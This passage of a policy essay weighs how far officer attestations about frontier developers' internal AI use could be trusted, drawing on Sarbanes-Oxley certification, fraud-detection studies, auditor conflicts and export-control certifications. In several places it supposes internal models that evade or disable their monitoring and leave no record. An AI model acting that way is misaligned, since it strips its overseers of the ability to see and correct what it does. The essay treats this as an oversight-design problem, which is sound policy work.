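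Other AI measures protect whistleblowers unevenly. The Illinois law protects employees who raise safety concerns and sets up confidential channels for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would create federal protections, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that the current text could exclude evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models. The group thinks the bill could also exclude employees who report violations of state AI laws, in which case it might not protect an engineer who reports a false SB 53 summary.

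### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on who exposes corporate lies comes from the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had brought each one to light. No single group dominated:

| Who exposed the fraud | Approximate share of cases |
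|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Other sources, including financial analysts and the companies themselves, exposed the remaining cases. Auditors exposed fewer cases than employees did, even though companies pay auditors to examine the books.

Several of these groups would be less able to uncover problems with internal AI use. Journalists and analysts rely largely on public information and people outside the company, and an unreleased model has no customers to interview. Industry regulators found frauds partly because they already supervised the companies, but California's officials have little power to supervise AI developers. Employees and auditors would therefore have to do more of the detection than they did in the study.

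In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result of coming forward. Given that risk, it is surprising that employees exposed as many frauds as they did.

Money seems to be part of why employees expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This is especially useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The reward may not account for the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

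*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same economists, estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. By comparing these companies with others, the economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Public companies' finances are checked by auditors, analysts and a specialized regulator. Internal AI use does not yet get comparable scrutiny, so the detection rate for false statements about it is probably well below a third.

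### What a bounty would be worth

Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud cases in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The SEC has since paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and copying the securities formula would achieve little because SB 53's fines are so small. A 10 to 30 percent share of the maximum $1 million fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, and an engineer who holds $5 million in company stock would be unlikely to risk it for that amount. Under the SEC's rule, the whistleblower would receive nothing, because the sanction has to exceed $1 million.

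The July FRONTIER Act could support much larger rewards. If a material misrepresentation in a developer's response to its outside assessment went uncorrected for 90 days and a court imposed the maximum daily fine, the fines would total $90 million. A securities-style reward would then be between $9 million and $27 million.

Daily fines could reward delay, because an employee who waits 90 days before reporting could earn nine times as much as one who waits 10. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI bounty would need a similar rule. Legislators could also authorize a fixed payment for information about a serious danger, whether or not it led to a fine. Fixed payments would suit AI better than finance, since the main purpose of an AI bounty is to learn about the danger early.

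### Who pays the auditor?

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested the effect of this conflict in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the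 limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The July FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this remedy. It bans financial ties and payments that depend on results, and it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which resembles the repeated measurements in Gujarat. But developers would still choose who checks them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of developers in the bill's top tier at roughly five, so a verification organization that upset one of them could lose about a fifth of its potential market.

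Supporters of the bill reply that licensing gives verification organizations a stronger reason to be honest. Fathom, which advocates independent verification of AI, likes that these organizations would compete and that the government could revoke the license of any whose work proved unreliable. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation adds that the verifiers can adapt to new risks faster than standards written into law.

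Competition helps only if developers want a thorough check, and some will prefer a lenient one. Much therefore depends on the threat of losing a license. The bill designs this threat fairly well, since an organization would lose its license if its clients' models turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a good reason to report bad news, perhaps too much of it. The threat of a lawsuit would add little, because the bill shields licensed organizations from nearly all claims over a catastrophe unless they engaged in willful misconduct. Congress could strengthen the design by having the Under Secretary assign verification organizations to developers.

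### Are there enough people who can do it?

Few people know how to test whether a frontier model can evade its monitors, and many of them work for the developers. People often move between developers and outside roles. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of misconduct, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it.

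The White House deadline makes the shortage more pressing. Six companies agreed in early December to hire auditors by the end of the month, which leaves little time for a new profession to form. Some may hire general accounting or consulting firms, whose staff can check documents but may not recognize a weak test of a model.

The laws allow more time. Illinois does not require assessments until 2028, and the July FRONTIER Act would not require them until a year after the government licensed the first organization able to do them. That organization could hire specialists for parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough of these organizations and whether they were independent of the industry.

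A precise attestation also reduces the skill that an audit requires. Deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk takes rare expertise, but a generalist can check whether a company ran the tests its officer listed and reported all the results. Regulators could use generalists for these checks and save specialists for judging whether the tests were adequate.

### Audits in a company that changes every day

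An annual audit may also miss most of what happens. The day after the auditor leaves, a developer could give an internal model permission to launch training runs. Even within the audited period, if three log entries record an evasion, an auditor who reads a random 5% of entries has about a 14% chance of finding at least one of them.

This is less of a problem if the company keeps good records, because software can search a year of logs in January and find what happened in July. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. The July text supports the worry about records, because it requires companies to keep audit reports and the materials behind outside assessments, but not the raw logs of how they use their models. An auditor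 also can't find an event that nobody recorded, and Anthropic's offline monitoring doesn't cover all internal use.

The bill does account for changes between assessments. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment after an incident or a substantial change in a company's operations. The seven-day reporting rule also applies when a verification organization finds that new capabilities or other changes have invalidated its earlier approval.

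But the seven days start only when the verification organization reaches that conclusion, and the bill doesn't require the developer to tell it about a change in internal use. An employee could alert the organization, at some personal risk. Congress could also require the officer who signed the last statement to correct it within a week of any material change and send the correction to the organization.

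## Did executive certification make company accounts more honest?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 combined executive certification of accounts with audits and whistleblower protections at American public companies. Some kinds of accounting manipulation became less common afterwards, but there is little evidence that executives' signatures were the main reason. Prosecutors and regulators have rarely needed a signature to punish a lie, and researchers have struggled to separate the effect of certification from that of the act's other reforms.

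### What executives certify

Section 302 of the act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies to the chief executive and finance chief of every company that files periodic reports with the SEC. In each annual and quarterly report, they have to certify that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading;
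- to their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, involving managers or employees with a significant role in those controls;
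- they have disclosed any significant changes to the controls since the evaluation.

The claims about the truth of the report are limited to what the officers know, so an ignorant officer could make them honestly. But an officer who has never looked at the controls can't honestly certify having evaluated them, because the claims about the officers' own conduct have no such limit.

An AI law could copy this. A chief technology officer who certified that they knew of no internal models evading monitoring would also have to certify that they had set up a system to alert them to evasions and had checked in the past three months that it worked.

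Section 906, part of the federal criminal code (Title 18), requires a separate certificate that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so willfully. The statute doesn't define the difference, and it is hard to see how an officer could knowingly certify a false report without doing so willfully. According to the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002), the section also appears to set no criminal penalty for an officer who submits no certificate.

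Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and requires the company's auditor to report on that assessment. The U.S. Code exempts smaller companies and "emerging growth" companies from the auditor requirement.

### The criminal certificate in court

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial on a section 906 charge. Prosecutors said HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. They charged Scrushy with three counts of willfully certifying false reports, along with older offenses such as mail and wire fraud. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and two of them, William Owens and Weston Smith, admitted violating the certification provisions. Scrushy argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. In June 2005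 the jury acquitted him on every count.

Even with the certificate, prosecutors still had to prove what Scrushy knew. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of WorldCom, who also claimed ignorance. Prosecutors in that case used ordinary fraud law and had no certificate. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* suggested that a certification charge in trials like Ebbers's would probably have added "just one more guilty count."

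The HealthSouth case still offers some support for requiring signatures, because the requirement seems to have frightened the people who knew about the fraud, though it didn't stop them from signing. According to the SEC's complaint, senior officers told Scrushy in mid-2002 that they were worried about having to certify the accounts, and he agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings. Smith still signed a false certificate that August, but he went to federal prosecutors the following March.

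Prosecutors have won section 906 cases since then. In 2017 a New York jury convicted Brian Block, the former finance chief of American Realty Capital Properties, who had put invented figures into a spreadsheet to inflate a measure of the company's performance. Two of the six counts were for submitting false certifications. The others were for conspiracy, securities fraud and false filings, so Block would have been guilty of serious crimes even if he had never signed a certificate. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, far below the statutory maximum.

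Convictions for violating Sarbanes-Oxley directly seem to have been rare in the act's early years. A federal task force on corporate fraud said the act helped it win cases, mostly through plea deals, but only three of the finance chiefs it convicted had violated the act directly. The act also created a securities fraud offense, which played a role in more than 50 cases. That offense carries up to 25 years in prison, five more than for willfully signing a false certificate, and prosecutors can use it against people who never certified anything.

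### How the SEC uses the civil certificate

The SEC can bring civil cases over false section 302 certificates under Rule 13a-14, which implements the requirement. A civil case is easier to prove than a crime, so one might expect a signature to matter most in these cases.

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) studied more than two decades of these cases in *Unflexed Muscle* and found that enforcement against executives of S&P 500 companies was "nearly nonexistent." In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and chief financial officers under the rule between 2020 and 2024. By comparison, it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. Most of the executives it pursued under the rule worked at very small listed companies.

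The SEC had never brought a case based solely on a negligent certificate, and had apparently brought just one based solely on a knowingly false certificate. In the other cases, the certificate was an extra charge attached to an allegation of fraud. *SOX 302 Certifications* (Zito, 2020) reviewed five years of enforcement and similarly concluded that the SEC was reluctant to act without an underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

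The SEC rarely relies on the certificate even when it finds a false report, so deterring executives from signing false certificates wouldn't fully explain the low number of cases. Steinberg and Steinberg see a deliberate policy of leaving top executives at large companies alone. They do find the certificate useful in settlements, where it gives both sides a lesser charge to agree on. The SEC has settled many claims of negligent certification, but adds a fraud claim if the executive chooses to fight.

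Uncertainty about the law may also have discouraged cases. In *SEC v. Jensen*, the SEC sued two former executives of Basin Water, a water treatment company, over its revenue figures. They argued that the rule punished only a failure to file a certificate, and the trial court agreed. In 2016, 14 years after Congress passed the act, the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that a certificate also has to be truthful.

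According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the majority did not decide what state of mind the SEC must prove. Judge Bea, concurring, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. Steinberg and Steinberg think negligence is enough, and Zito reads section 302 as implying strict liability. An AI law could avoid this argument by specifying the state of mind in the clause that requires the signature.

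The certificate has been most useful when the lie concerned the signer's own conduct:

- Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, describes a complaint that a chief executive had signed both a company filing and the certificate without reading either. The same complaint alleged forged auditors' reports, so the SEC had plenty of other charges available.
- In a case against two executives of the technology company QSGI, described by Mondaq (2014), the SEC alleged that they had certified an evaluation of the company's controls that they had not carried out. It also alleged that a management report had falsely said the chief executive took part.
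- An early case concerned a chief executive who had relied on the word of a 27-year-old executive vice president. Securities lawyers took it as a warning that a bare assurance from a colleague was not enough.

Ordinary fraud law doesn't fit so well when an executive certifies an evaluation that they skipped. The executive may honestly believe that the accounts are right, and they may even be right, but the certificate is still false. That is also fairly easy to prove, because investigators can ask for notes from the evaluation. This favors the approach in SB 1047's final text, which would have made officers describe what they had reviewed.

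### Recovering executives' pay

Section 304 allows the SEC to recover executives' pay without proving that they lied. If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonus and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first issued the faulty accounts, along with any profit from selling company stock in that period.

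Under section 304, executives may have to repay money even if they took no part in the misconduct. In 2009 the SEC sought about $4 million from Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing Jenkins of taking part in the company's fraud. Schreiber, Karron and Puri (2010), in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Developments in 2009*, called this an "aggressive policy" and warned senior officers about it. Jenkins settled for $2.8 million in 2011. In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the SEC that section 304 doesn't require misconduct by the executive. In a separate case in 2010, the Second Circuit held that a company can't reimburse its officers for these payments, so the indemnities that usually protect officers don't cover them.

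Pay recovery does not require proof of what the executive knew, which was the hardest part of the earlier deterrence calculation. Suppose a chief executive receives a $3 million bonus and makes $5 million from selling shares in the year after a false report. If misconduct by anyone at the company leads to a restatement, the chief executive owes $8 million. That possible loss gives the executive a reason to look for problems they could otherwise safely ignore.

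Clawbacks under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act require a restatement, not a false certificate, so the section's record is weak evidence of whether signatures work. The rule also gives executives a reason to resist correcting the accounts. An AI law that took back bonuses whenever a company corrected its internal-use summary could have the same effect, unless it exempted companies that made the correction before anyone asked.

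### Did investors believe the oath?

A natural experiment took place before the act was in force. On June 27, 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for most of the companies was August 14.

If investors doubted the accounts and believed the oaths, share prices should have risen when executives signed. Researchers tested this with event studies, which compare each stock's return on a given day with the return one would expect from its usual relationship to the market:

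abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the stock usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1%, the stock's expected return is 1.2%. If the stock rises 1.7%, its abnormal return is 0.5 percentage points.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, examined the 688 companies with the August deadline. It found no significant price reaction when executives certified, and none on the day after the deadline for companies whose executives hadn't. Trading volume and volatility didn't change significantly either. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

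The way companies responded makes this plausible. More than 95% of the 688 certified on time, and the rest were already in bankruptcy or had well-publicized accounting problems. According to the SEC's count in Mondo Visione's *SEC Staff Completes Processing of CEO, CFO Statements*, reports were due from 691 companies, and officers of only one neither filed nor got an extension. Almost every company certified, and HealthSouth's executives also swore on time, so the signatures couldn't help investors tell honest companies from dishonest ones.

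Banks may have been an exception. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) studied 40 of the 44 bank holding companies that the order covered. Their total abnormal return from certification was between 0.85% and 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. On the day they certified, only banks that signed at least five days before the deadline had a significant gain. Hirtle suggests that the first few signatures may have resolved most of investors' uncertainty about the other banks.

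The reaction was stronger for banks that outsiders would find harder to assess, such as those with many risky loans or a disputed credit rating. Analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings also varied less in the following year. This is encouraging for AI, since outsiders can see even less of a developer's internal models than of a bank's loans. But Federal Reserve examiners already spot-checked the banks' figures, so investors may have trusted the oaths because lying would have been risky, whereas no examiner checks an AI developer's logs.

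Other studies of the same order disagree about its effect on companies in general. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that companies whose executives certified had positive abnormal returns on average. Griffin and Lont's *Taking the Oath* concluded that the order changed how investors responded to financial reports, but according to Hirtle it found higher volatility and no significant abnormal returns. *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification* found larger gains when the chief executive owned more of the company's stock or sat on more outside boards, so investors may have considered who was signing.

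These disagreements are hard to resolve because many companies certified within days of each other, in a turbulent summer when President Bush also signed the act. Even a clear price increase would show only that investors found the oath reassuring, not that the accounts were true.

### Did the accounts change?

The best-known study of the accounts themselves is *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys. It covers American companies from 1987 to 2005 and distinguishes two ways of making profits look better.

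A company can inflate its reported profit in two ways. One is to manipulate accruals, the entries that record income or costs before any cash changes hands. A company that expects customers to default on $10 million of bills could report an expected loss of only $5 million, which adds $5 million to its reported profit. The other is to change what the company does. It could cut $5 million from research, or offer discounts in December to bring forward sales from January. The accounts are then accurate, but the company may be worse off.

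Cohen and colleagues estimated the accruals expected from a company's sales and assets, and treated large unexplained differences as a sign of manipulation. They treated unusually low cash flow, high production costs or low spending on items such as research and advertising as signs of changes in real activity. Manipulation of accruals rose until 2002 and fell significantly after the act. Changes in real activity had been declining, but increased significantly after the act. Companies that only just met an earnings target then relied less on accruals and more on changes in real activity than similar companies had before the act.

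This is reasonable evidence that the act made accounts more accurate, and also that some companies found another way to reach the same figure. AI developers might do something similar. If a law required them to report only evasions that occurred outside designed tests, a developer could run more of its risky work as tests, which would keep its report true without making its models safer.

The fall in accrual manipulation is hard to attribute to the signatures. The act also created a regulator for auditors, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, strengthened audit committees and protected whistleblowers. Arthur Andersen collapsed the same year, and executives saw their peers go to prison. Certification soon applied to every public company, so there was no similar group without it to use as a comparison.

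Comparisons among companies covered by the act are more informative about audits than about signatures. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared small companies just above $75 million in publicly held stock, which had to comply with section 404 first, with those just below. Iliev found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed substantial costs. Officers in both groups signed certificates, so the difference came from the review of controls that section 404 required.

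GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that companies Congress had permanently exempted from the auditor's check generally restated their accounts more often than companies that had to undergo it. The exempt companies were smaller, which may explain part of the gap. But their executives signed the same certificates as executives at larger companies, and this apparently wasn't enough to bring their restatement rate down to the same level.

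Evidence from India is more favorable to certification. The Companies Act of 2013 led to mandatory certification of annual accounts, but not of quarterly results. A manager with a profit of 1.98 million rupees has a reason to report 2 million instead, so manipulation can leave too many zeros and too few nines as the second digits of reported profits. Before the change, the number of zeros and nines in Indian companies' annual profits differed from the expected number by a statistically significant amount. Afterwards the difference was no longer significant. Quarterly profits showed no such improvement.

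Supporters of certification would predict roughly this result, since the same companies produced both sets of figures. But auditors examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, and the 2013 law also changed auditing in other ways. The signature may have helped, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

Restatement counts don't settle the question either. American companies restated their accounts more often in the years after the act, with a peak in 2006. Accounts could have been getting worse, or companies and auditors could have started finding old errors. Regulators should expect the same ambiguity in AI. If reported evasions doubled in the first year of a new attestation rule, the rule might well be exposing evasions that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

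All of these counts leave out undetected fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, whose paper put the detection rate at about a third, also estimate that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. They put the cost at 1.6% of the companies' market value each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

If a third of these frauds come to light, about 3% of large companies are committing a fraud that will be discovered and nearly 7% are committing one that won't. The estimate relies on frauds that were already under way when Arthur Andersen collapsed, so it mostly describes the period before certification. It shows how much fraud audited companies could hide then, but doesn't measure how much the act reduced fraud.

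### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Certification is well suited to company accounts, partly because accountants share standards that make a false statement easier to recognize. They argue about difficult cases, but they have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue. AI developers have no comparable rules on when a model's behavior counts as evading its monitors, so an officer who reports no evasions might be using a narrow definition rather than lying.

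A company's transactions also leave records outside the company. If it claims to hold $200 million in a bank account, the auditor can write to the bank. If it invents sales, it will eventually run short of the cash those sales should have brought in. But an internal model that disables its monitoring may leave no such record, and nothing is bound to expose it later unless something goes badly wrong.

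Besides auditors, investors and short sellers also have reason to check a company's accounts. Investors who lose money can sue, and short sellers profit from exposing false accounts. But nobody who reads a confidential summary of internal AI use loses money when it turns out to be false.

HealthSouth was subject to accounting standards and had a ledger, an outside auditor and thousands of investors, but its executives still falsified its earnings for years. An attestation about internal AI use would have much less support of this kind.

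AI developers' certifications may be easier to check than company accounts in some ways. Many accounting figures depend on judgment, such as estimates of how many customers will fail to pay, but the number of evasions a security team logged is a matter of fact. There are also only a handful of developers building the most advanced models, so a modest team of inspectors could examine all of their reports. The SEC oversees thousands of companies and can't look closely at most of them.

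### Which AI developers already certify their reports?

Most of the leading American developers now belong to listed companies or plan to list. Their status in December 2026 is:

| Developer | Status | Officer certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | Listed for years | Every quarter |
| SpaceX, which develops the Grok models | Listed in June 2026 | Required since listing |
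| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | Required with its first periodic report |
| OpenAI | Filed a confidential draft in June 2026 | Not yet required |

Anthropic filed its public registration statement on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). Its share sale the following month raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. OpenAI has filed confidentially for an IPO, and ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) describes the filing as preliminary. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

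A registration statement doesn't need a section 302 certificate, but the chief executive, finance chief and most of the directors have to sign it. The law is stricter than for certificates in one respect, because investors can sue the signers over a material falsehood without proving that they knew of it. To avoid liability, the signers have to show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the statement said. This defense is much like SB 53's good-faith exception, but under this law individuals are liable as well as the company.

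In the later certificates, officers certify that, to their knowledge, the whole report is free of material falsehoods, not just the accounts. That includes anything it says about AI risk. Suppose a listed developer's annual report warns that its internal models "could" evade monitoring, when its security team has already logged three cases. Courts have found such warnings misleading when the event had already happened, as the Ninth Circuit did in a 2021 case against Alphabet. An officer who knew about the three cases and signed anyway could be liable for a false certificate.

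But the developer could avoid this by not mentioning evasion. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main federal rule against misleading investors. A false statement must also be material to investors. Three contained evasions might not affect the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even though a safety official would want to know about them.

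Officers also have to evaluate the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that collect information for its SEC reports. These can cover much more than finances. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including that it lacked an adequate system for getting employees' complaints of workplace misconduct to the people who wrote its disclosures. The SEC didn't allege that any report was false, and Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. By the SEC's reasoning, a listed developer that described its business as depending on safe models might need a system for getting the security team's log to the lawyers who draft its reports.

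Disclosure controls cover only what a company has to put in reports to the SEC, though, so they don't extend to the quarterly summary that a developer sends to Cal OES. No auditor checks them as a whole, because section 404 is limited to financial reporting. The SEC also lets a newly listed company wait until its second annual report before an auditor checks its financial reporting controls. For SpaceX and Anthropic, that report will probably be in early 2028.

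California could require the officers who certify a listed developer's SEC reports to certify that the controls used for those reports also cover its internal-use summary, and that they have evaluated those controls in the past 90 days. Listed developers already have these controls, so the requirement would add little work, and officials could ask to see the evaluation.

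## Do export-control certifications hold when the conduct is out of sight?

A chip shipped abroad leaves fewer traces than company accounts, which can be followed through banks, customers and investors. Once the chip reaches a foreign data center, the American government can rarely see who uses it, so export control depends heavily on statements that sellers and buyers sign. These statements have often failed to stop determined smugglers. The one most like an attestation about internal AI use is a certification about the technology a foreign employee will see, and it seems to have gone almost entirely unenforced.

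### What sellers and buyers sign

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive commercial goods, software and technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that applicants must certify their claims in all export licensing. The purchaser and the final recipient often sign a form too, BIS-711, in which they state how they will use the goods and promise to report any change. Arms exports fall under separate rules with their own ban on false statements, which covers a "nontransfer and use certificate" (FindLaw, *Misrepresentation and omission of facts*).

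The validated end-user program, which began in 2007, relies on trust in individual customers. Approved customers can receive specified goods without a license for each shipment. In return, they certify how they will use the goods, keep records and agree to let American officials visit. In 2025 Commerce decided to withdraw this status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China. It didn't have to prove that either company had lied, so withdrawal is much easier to use than prosecution.

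The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* sets out the general ban on falsehoods in section 764.2(g) of the export regulations. Nobody may make a false or misleading statement or certification, or conceal a material fact, in an export investigation, in an export control document or in connection with an export. The ban covers statements to any federal agency, including those made indirectly through someone else.

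The section doesn't mention knowledge, and a federal appeals court held in 1993 that the Commerce Department could impose civil export penalties without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. An exporter who unknowingly repeats a buyer's lie therefore runs some risk of a penalty.

Every statement is also treated as continuing, so the person who made it must correct it in writing as soon as they receive information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to a material change. Suppose a developer told a regulator in October that its internal models had no access to its training systems, then gave them access in November. Under a rule like this, the developer would have to report the change immediately instead of waiting for the next quarterly summary.

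The maximum civil penalty for each export-control violation is about $374,000 (adjusted for inflation in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a $100 million shipment, the maximum is $200 million, compared with SB 53's flat cap of $1 million. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a chipmaker more than any fine.

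Executives are occasionally fined personally. Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents* describes a case against Mark Vorobik, the chief executive of Edco. But his alleged false statement was to investigators, not in a certificate.

### What sellers must certify to send advanced chips to China

Until January 2026, Commerce presumed that it would refuse a license to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for applicants who provide a long certification. Among other things, the seller has to:

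- certify that the exports won't delay orders from American customers or divert manufacturing capacity from them;
- show that the total computing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product;
- confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them;
- obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, and pass them to BIS;
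- list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- verify that a buyer who rents out computing power won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

An independent laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time.

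The laboratory confirms only what the chips can do. The greater worry is what the buyer does with them, but nobody has to check that independently, and the seller largely passes along what the buyer says. If a Chinese data center lies about its customers, the seller may have signed the certification in good faith, and an American prosecutor may never be able to reach the person who lied.

BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It doesn't say how it would confirm who logs in to a data center in Shanghai. It also expected the rule to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That is too short to investigate a foreign data center's remote users, though official estimates of paperwork are often unrealistic.

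Commerce has since gone further by announcing an interim rule that brings controls on remote access to advanced computing closer to those on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A remote user can be thousands of miles from the chips, and customs officers have no shipment to inspect. Enforcing this rule will probably be more like overseeing internal AI use than stopping smuggled servers.

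### The visa form that asks about access inside a company

Export law already covers some conduct entirely inside an American office. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee there, the law generally treats this as an export to the employee's country, known as a deemed export. The rule covers most people on work visas but not permanent residents.

Since February 2011, employers seeking H-1B visas for skilled workers, or visas in three similar categories, have had to complete an export-control certification in Part 6 of Form I-129, the petition for a foreign worker. The employer certifies that it has reviewed the export rules for both commercial and military technology. It then ticks a box to state either that it doesn't need a license to give the worker the technology involved in the job, or that it does need one and will keep the worker away from the technology until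 it has the license.

Someone authorized to act for the employer signs the petition under penalty of perjury. A person who knowingly lies in it could face up to five years in prison for perjury or up to ten for visa fraud. The general federal law on false statements also applies, since the form goes to a federal agency.

Part 6 is probably the closest thing in American law to an attestation about internal AI use. The company states who will have access to what inside the company, where officials can't see. It must also vouch for its own conduct, so if it ticks either box without having reviewed the export rules, it has made a false statement, even if the worker didn't need a license.

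Yet no prosecution based solely on a false answer in Part 6 appears to be publicly known. The immigration service approved about 400,000 H-1B petitions in fiscal year 2024, so it seems very unlikely that every employer has answered correctly since 2011. More likely, nobody checks the answers. Immigration officers receive the form, but Commerce has most of the expertise to judge whether commercial technology needs a license. The person who signs may not know whether a license is needed either. Human resources staff or outside immigration lawyers often prepare these petitions, and they have to rely on a manager's description of the job.

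The government does sometimes punish the underlying conduct, as in these two cases, neither of which depended on a false visa form. In 2014 Intevac, a California equipment maker, paid $115,000 to settle charges that included giving a Russian employee access to controlled technology without a license. According to BIS, the access continued even after the company had applied for a license, which is what an employer promises to prevent by checking the second box in Part 6. BIS learned of the problem because Intevac reported it. In an earlier case under the arms rules, a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison for offenses that included letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data on military drones.

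A truthful answer can also go out of date. Suppose a company hires a Chinese engineer to work on its website and correctly ticks the first box. A year later it moves the engineer to a project on controlled chip designs. The company now needs a license, but it may have no reason to file a new petition. Section 764.2(g) might require it to correct its earlier answer, since the section covers statements to any federal agency in connection with an export, but this seems to be untested. Attestations about AI would go out of date much faster, because an engineer can change a model's permissions in minutes.

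Employers run a legal risk if they treat every foreigner as an export-control risk. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizens. An employer may therefore be more likely to face a penalty for checking too aggressively than for making an incorrect certification.

### Seagate and Cadence

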